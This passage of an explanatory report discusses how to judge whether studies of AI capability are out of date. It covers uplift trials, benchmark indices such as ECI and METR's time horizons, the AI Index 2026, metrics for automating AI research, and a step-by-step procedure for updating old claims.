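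Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't settle the question, even for the models it tested. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of 22 steps.

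Participants often struggled to get accurate answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial set out to measure what novices get from AI rather than the most an expert could get, so this struggle is not a flaw in the trial. But the result could change if people become better at using the models, even if the models stay the same.

The trial began on 26 June 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly eight months later. At the recent rate of one new ECI record every 53 days, that is long enough for four or five new records. By December 2026 the models were about a year and a half old.

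Later studies don't answer the same question with newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which, on eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That effect is much larger, but the tasks required no laboratory skills. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices planned an experiment on paper with either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. Reflection is only in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models, so the effect of late-2026 models on novices in a laboratory is still largely unknown.

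### Which findings last

Levels of performance go out of date fastest, along with the lists of failures, rankings and prices that depend on them. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of First Proof's ten problems. Four months later, the best system solved nine problems in a new set. The cost of running OpenAI's model on the test fell from $117 to $36 over the same period, even though it solved two more problems. OpenAI's o3 clearly beat the other models Metaculus compared in mid-2025, but its bot came fourth in spring 2026.

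Causal designs usually last longer. Whichever model researchers test, random assignment lets them separate the effect of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. But METR's second trial shows that a good design can stop working once many programmers refuse to work without AI, because it is then hard to find a fair control group. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

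Explanations of how AI helps or hinders people can outlast the model too. Programmers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time came partly from how people judge their own speed, which a better model doesn't automatically improve. Becker and colleagues also found that programmers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. This kind of work was still a problem a year later. *Vibe Coding* cites May 2026 data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams, in which review time and bugs were growing several times faster than individual output.

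Some weaknesses persist through several generations of models. Agents already did worse on messy tasks in March 2025, and in November 2026 models still couldn't design evaluations that METR found useful or meet Epoch AI's standard for its employees. These examples are strong because researchers tested the models that were current at the time.

Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, may be another lasting limitation, though the evidence is weaker. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on them. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts at the institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these questions in November 2026. They expected gradual improvement but hadn't finished their new test.

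### When "newer models fix it" is an excuse

Almost any published study tests a model that is no longer the newest, so anyone can dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the model is out of date. If that objection were always accepted, it would rule out nearly all evidence except people's impressions of the latest model. METR's first trial showed how unreliable those impressions can be.

A disappointing result is not always due to an old model. Becker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which an older AI tool gave programmers a 56% speed-up. Their own trial, at METR, found a slowdown even though it used much newer models. The programmers in the 2023 experiment were building a basic web server, a simple and common task, while those in the METR trial were changing large projects they already knew well.

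People have also announced too early that newer models had overcome a weakness. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* disputed some of these claims, arguing that AI systems often lacked current information and were poor at quantitative reasoning. The bots' deficit in Metaculus's late 2024 contest wasn't statistically significant, which might have seemed to support the optimists, but the bots lost clearly in the next two contests. The near-tie in spring 2026 is better evidence of parity because its confidence interval is less than half as wide.

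A claim that a newer model has overcome a weakness needs support from a retest on comparable work, and so does a claim that a failure reported in 2025 is still true of AI in December 2026. As Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Past progress makes improvement a reasonable guess, especially on verifiable tasks, but it can't show that a particular weakness has gone.

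## How to follow the trend and update an old claim

Several organisations publish new measurements of AI within days or weeks of a major release, so a reader can often check an old claim fairly quickly. Six kinds of source cover most needs. Five had new results in November 2026, and the sixth, Stanford's AI Index, comes out once a year.

### Where to look

| Source | What it measures | How often | Delay | Main blind spot |
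|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Performance across dozens of benchmarks | When a model has enough results | Days, with later revisions | Work that no benchmark covers |
| METR's time horizon page | Length of software task a model can complete | Irregularly | Usually weeks | Missing models and messy work |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Performance on a different mix of tests | Around major releases | Days | Rankings that depend on the mix |
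| Stanford's AI Index | Published results in many fields, including robotics and law | Yearly | Months to more than a year | The newest models |
| Developers' system cards | The developer's own tests of a model | With major models | Little or none | Tests and conditions that the developer chose |
| Outside assessments with company access | Unreleased models and internal data | Rarely | Weeks | Evidence that the company withholds |

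Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the best starting point for following the overall pace of AI progress. Bogaart and colleagues reported an ECI score for Claude Fable 5.2 two days after Anthropic released the model on 9 November, but early scores can change, as GPT-6 Astra's did. The index also has separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a chart that converts an ECI score into the expected result on each benchmark.

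METR's page is slower, adding Claude Opus 4.5 after 25 days, GPT-5.2 after 55 and Gemini 3 Pro after 77. After its update of 8 May 2026, it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models, so a model's absence from the chart doesn't mean it did badly. The update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026 is the better source for recent models because it includes longer tasks.

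A system card is a developer's description of a model and its tests. Some cards now include evidence about real work. For example, the Google figures that Naam compared with benchmark extrapolations come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. But developers choose what to publish, and Stanford HAI notes that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' own.

Cards can also contain an outsider's findings. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by METR (2026), which judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

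This summary came out on 9 November, but METR made the observations in it on 23 September. METR's much more detailed assessment of Anthropic came out four days before the summary and covered events up to late October, so anyone sorting the two by publication date would mistake the older evidence for the newer. The detailed assessment has a different weakness, which is that Anthropic redacted parts of it.

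### The AI Index 2026

Stanford's report is the broadest of the six sources and the slowest to reflect new results. Its 2026 edition mostly describes 2025, with some rankings from March 2026, so its newest figures were about nine months old by December.

The report's main finding about measurement is that AI is improving faster than the tests, so benchmarks designed to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be hard for AI and to favour human experts, frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

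The top companies' models have also converged. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, people would prefer the first model's answer to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. Competitors can improve quickly and still stay close together, so this doesn't mean progress has levelled off.

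It helps to find out how a number was produced. For example, the report describes performance on the software test SWE-bench Verified as rising from about 60% to nearly 100% in 2025, but it also gives raw scores of 76% to 77% for leading models from late that year. The figure of nearly 100% appears to be a percentage of the human baseline rather than a raw score.

The report also gives an error rate of 42% for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its chart labels this number "Precision@50", which means the share of real errors among the 50 questions that a method flags as most suspicious. The text gives the method's best precision as 84%, which is 42 out of 50. The 42 is therefore probably the number of faulty questions among those 50, which would make the error rate for the whole test much lower.

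### Metrics for AI research automation

None of these sources regularly tracks how much AI speeds up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track this and to check whether people can still oversee the research, including the following:

| Metric | Who could collect it |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Companies |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Companies |
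| Staff surveys about productivity | Companies, using surveys that outsiders design |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, using software that outsiders build |
| Number of researchers | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
| How companies divide their computing power | Companies, governments, or outsiders using public sources |
| Capital's share of research spending | Companies and governments |
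| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Companies and governments, using surveys that outsiders design |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Companies and governments |
| Reviews of how well oversight worked | Companies |
| Lists of what AI has permission to do | Companies |

Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. This might answer Anthropic's objection that details of its research could help competitors.

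No single metric is enough. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on researchers, and a year later spends $9 billion and $4 billion. Capital's share of this spending has risen from 60% to 69%. AI may have taken over some of the researchers' work, or chips may have become more expensive. Figures on how researchers spend their time would help distinguish these explanations. Data on hiring and computing would help test METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

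Some of this evidence is starting to appear. OpenAI has published data on how much its researchers use agents, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing anything as detailed. METR's pilot trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

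This design avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second trial of programmers, because nobody has to work without AI. It also measures progress in hours of human work, which have a fixed meaning, rather than in points. But the result covers one task with an easily measured goal, and shows only how much better one model was than another, not how much AI helps in total.

### A procedure for old claims

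1. Find the exact model and the date of the test, which may be much earlier than the date of publication.
2. Check which tools, how many attempts and how much computing the testers allowed, and what the score means.
3. List the frontier models that have come out since.
4. Look for newer results on the same version of the test.
5. If there are none, look for evidence from a similar task under similar conditions.
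6. Restate the claim with its date, and say how far the newer evidence supports a change.

A good claim to try this on is the AI Index's statement that agents "still fail roughly one in three attempts" on structured benchmarks. Its main example is OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, where the best accuracy was 66.3%.

The report lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 61.4%, so the record of 66.3% belongs to a different system, probably from late 2025.

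The one-in-three failure rate, about 34%, is for a single attempt. If the agent could tell when it had failed, and a second attempt were independent of the first, the rate would drop to about 11%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. According to the report, the agent's 66.3% success rate is within 6 points of human performance, so people also failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

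The record ECI score rose from about 155 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026. That is a gain of about 19 points in 11 months, compared with the usual 14 points a year.

When Epoch AI scored the AI Digest's forecasts, it put the best OSWorld result at the end of 2025 at 72.6%. Epoch AI and the AI Index may have used different versions of the test or different agent software. If their results are comparable, agents had already matched people on OSWorld before the AI Index came out, and their failure rate was closer to one in four than "one in three".

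The 2025 trend gives a rough idea of what to expect from newer models. The top score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% that year, a gain of about 2.1 in log-odds. The same gain in 2026 would bring it to about 96%, unless faulty tasks make that score impossible. This is a guess to compare with published results and can't replace them.

**Similar tasks.** Claude Opus 4.5 had a software time horizon of about five hours in late 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had one of about 40 hours by September 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But when Epoch AI tested six models in October on 11 tasks from its own office work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, it concluded that they could not yet do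 its staff's jobs. Hong reached a similar conclusion in November with newer models.

**The updated claim**

In late 2025, the best agents failed between 27% and 34% of OSWorld's tasks, about as many as people did. Their failure rate on such short, well-defined tasks is probably much lower in December 2026, but agents still don't meet Epoch AI's standard for whole pieces of office work.

The fifth step can mislead when the tasks are less similar than they look. The AI Index also reports that robots succeeded in 12% of real household tasks, but in 89.4% of tasks in RLBench, a simulation of handling objects. If success in simulation is such a poor guide to success in real homes, progress in software is an even worse one. Without a newer test in real homes, a writer should keep the original date on the 12% figure and not assume that it has risen in line with other fields.

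### Reading a new release

The expected result should be written down before the model comes out. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September. Because the forecast included a range, we can tell that this was a surprise but not an extreme one. Without a written forecast, people could easily have decided afterwards that they had expected 40 hours all along.

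The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in between, and such changes can look like progress. When METR revised its task collection in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. A new score should therefore be compared with a trend line from the same version of the test.

Single scores are also uncertain. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the ECI, with a range from 149 to 157. At 14 points a year, that range covers almost seven months of progress.

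By comparison, steady progress would add only about 2 points with each new record, which comes about every 53 days. If the pace doubled, the next record should add about 4 points. That 2-point difference is too small to detect with one model.

After a little more than four months, however, a doubled pace would put the record about 5 points above the old line, which is roughly the margin of error for a forecast from the trend. Two or three new records usually take between three and a half and five months, so it makes sense to wait for that many before announcing a new slope, preferably from more than one company, because consecutive models from the same developer may share an unusual strength.

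A second index or a breakdown by subject can show strengths of this kind, as Lee's breakdown did for GPT-6 Astra. If a model is far above the trend on one index and close to it on another, the difference may come from the mix of tests in each index.

Release timing can also affect the trend. METR was already evaluating Mythos 5.2 more than six weeks before the system card appeared. If a company began releasing its models two months sooner after finishing them, its scores would appear about 2.3 points higher for their release dates. That would be a one-off jump, since the company couldn't keep shortening the delay.

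### Signs of steepening, steady growth and flattening

The table lists observations that would help tell the three patterns apart during 2027. The cut-offs are rough, and most lie between the current rate and a rate about twice or half as fast.

| Measure | Steepening | Steady growth | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record, over at least three new records | More than 20 points a year | About 14 points a year | Less than 10 points a year |
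| Time horizon on the same set of tasks | Doubles in less than 3 months | Doubles in about 4 months | Doubles in more than 6 months |
| Human time saved by a model four months newer, on a fixed research task | Speed-up well above 1.8 times | About 1.8 times | Close to 1 |
| Length of everyday research tasks that AI completes inside companies | Grows faster with each new model | Keeps its current growth rate | Barely grows |
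| Office work and designing evaluations, graded by experts | Quality improves more with each new model | Quality improves by similar amounts | Several new models bring little improvement |
| Household robots and learning from experience in games | Gains get larger on repeated tests | Gains stay about the same size | Scores stay low |

The first two rows have the most data but depend mostly on mathematics and programming. If only those rows showed a speed-up, the safest conclusion would be that AI was improving faster at tasks whose results can be checked. Epoch AI gave the same caution about its finding about 2024. Faster gains in the last three rows would be better evidence of a general acceleration.

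The lower rows have too little history to show a trend yet. METR's trial compared only two models, and Epoch AI first reported on its office tasks in October. Repeating these tests unchanged every few months would be more useful than replacing them, as long as the best models still have room to improve on them.

Flat scores are evidence that progress is levelling off only on tests where models still have room to improve. One example would be a test of office work on which every model stayed below the standard for a year. The evidence would be stronger if companies had kept increasing their computing power throughout that year, because otherwise a temporary shortage of chips could explain the slowdown.
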